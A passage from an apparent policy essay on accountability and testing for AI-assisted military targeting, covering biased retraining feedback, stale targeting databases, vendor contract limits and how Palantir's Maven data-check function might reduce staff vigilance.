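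Supporters add that models improve through use. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA, quoted in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, said that the agency structures analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. By his account, computer vision has already helped to choose which images the analyst looks at. Feedback collected this way contains many of the software's false positives and few of its misses. A model retrained on it may learn to ignore rocks but still miss the same trucks under trees. Randomly chosen clips from an audit would supply the missing examples, and a trial with no effect on decisions produces the same training data as operational use without the risk.

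The managers of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare project want to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test available, but nobody labels the ground truth there, so a system can build a good record because its mistakes went unexamined.

### Who answers for an error

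American officials usually place responsibility on the commander. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel covered by Military Times that a commander would ultimately answer for a lethal strike, not a machine or a software engineer. This keeps a person accountable, but it may not be the person who could have prevented the error. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for using a detector outside its approved conditions only if those conditions were written down and displayed on the screen.

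The data owner has to be accountable for old records. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main targeting database, and GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in it by 2020, as The Decoder reports. The agency can attach the date of the last check to every entry, even though it can't re-examine every site each month. If nobody had checked a site within, say, a year, the targeting software could then block its nomination until an analyst looked at a new image.

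Vendors know most about how their models fail, but American policy limits what they can do about it. Under a policy described by the Arms Control Association, they must accept that the military may put their models to "any lawful use", so they can't restrict a detector to cueing. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This is reasonable, since a company shouldn't be able to switch off a force's software in the middle of a war, but it means a vendor that discovers a serious fault can only report it. The contract should require the vendor to report such faults immediately, and the force should name an officer who can suspend the system within hours.

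The analyst is responsible for the check itself if they had enough time, access to the original video and the power to stop the strike. An analyst who had 72 seconds and only a map marker had none of these, so most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the process.

These boundaries can shift. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data after Minab, but it then added a function to Maven that checks that data. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many the function missed. Testers could measure this by planting 50 records they know to be out of date and counting how many the function finds.

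The function could also lead staff to check less. Suppose staff find half of the outdated records and the software finds 40%. If both search independently, they find 70% between them. If staff stop searching because they assume the software does it, only 40% are found, less than the 50% staff found before Palantir added the function. The contract and the approval should therefore list which records the function compares, how many outdated ones it found in tests, and who still has to check the rest.
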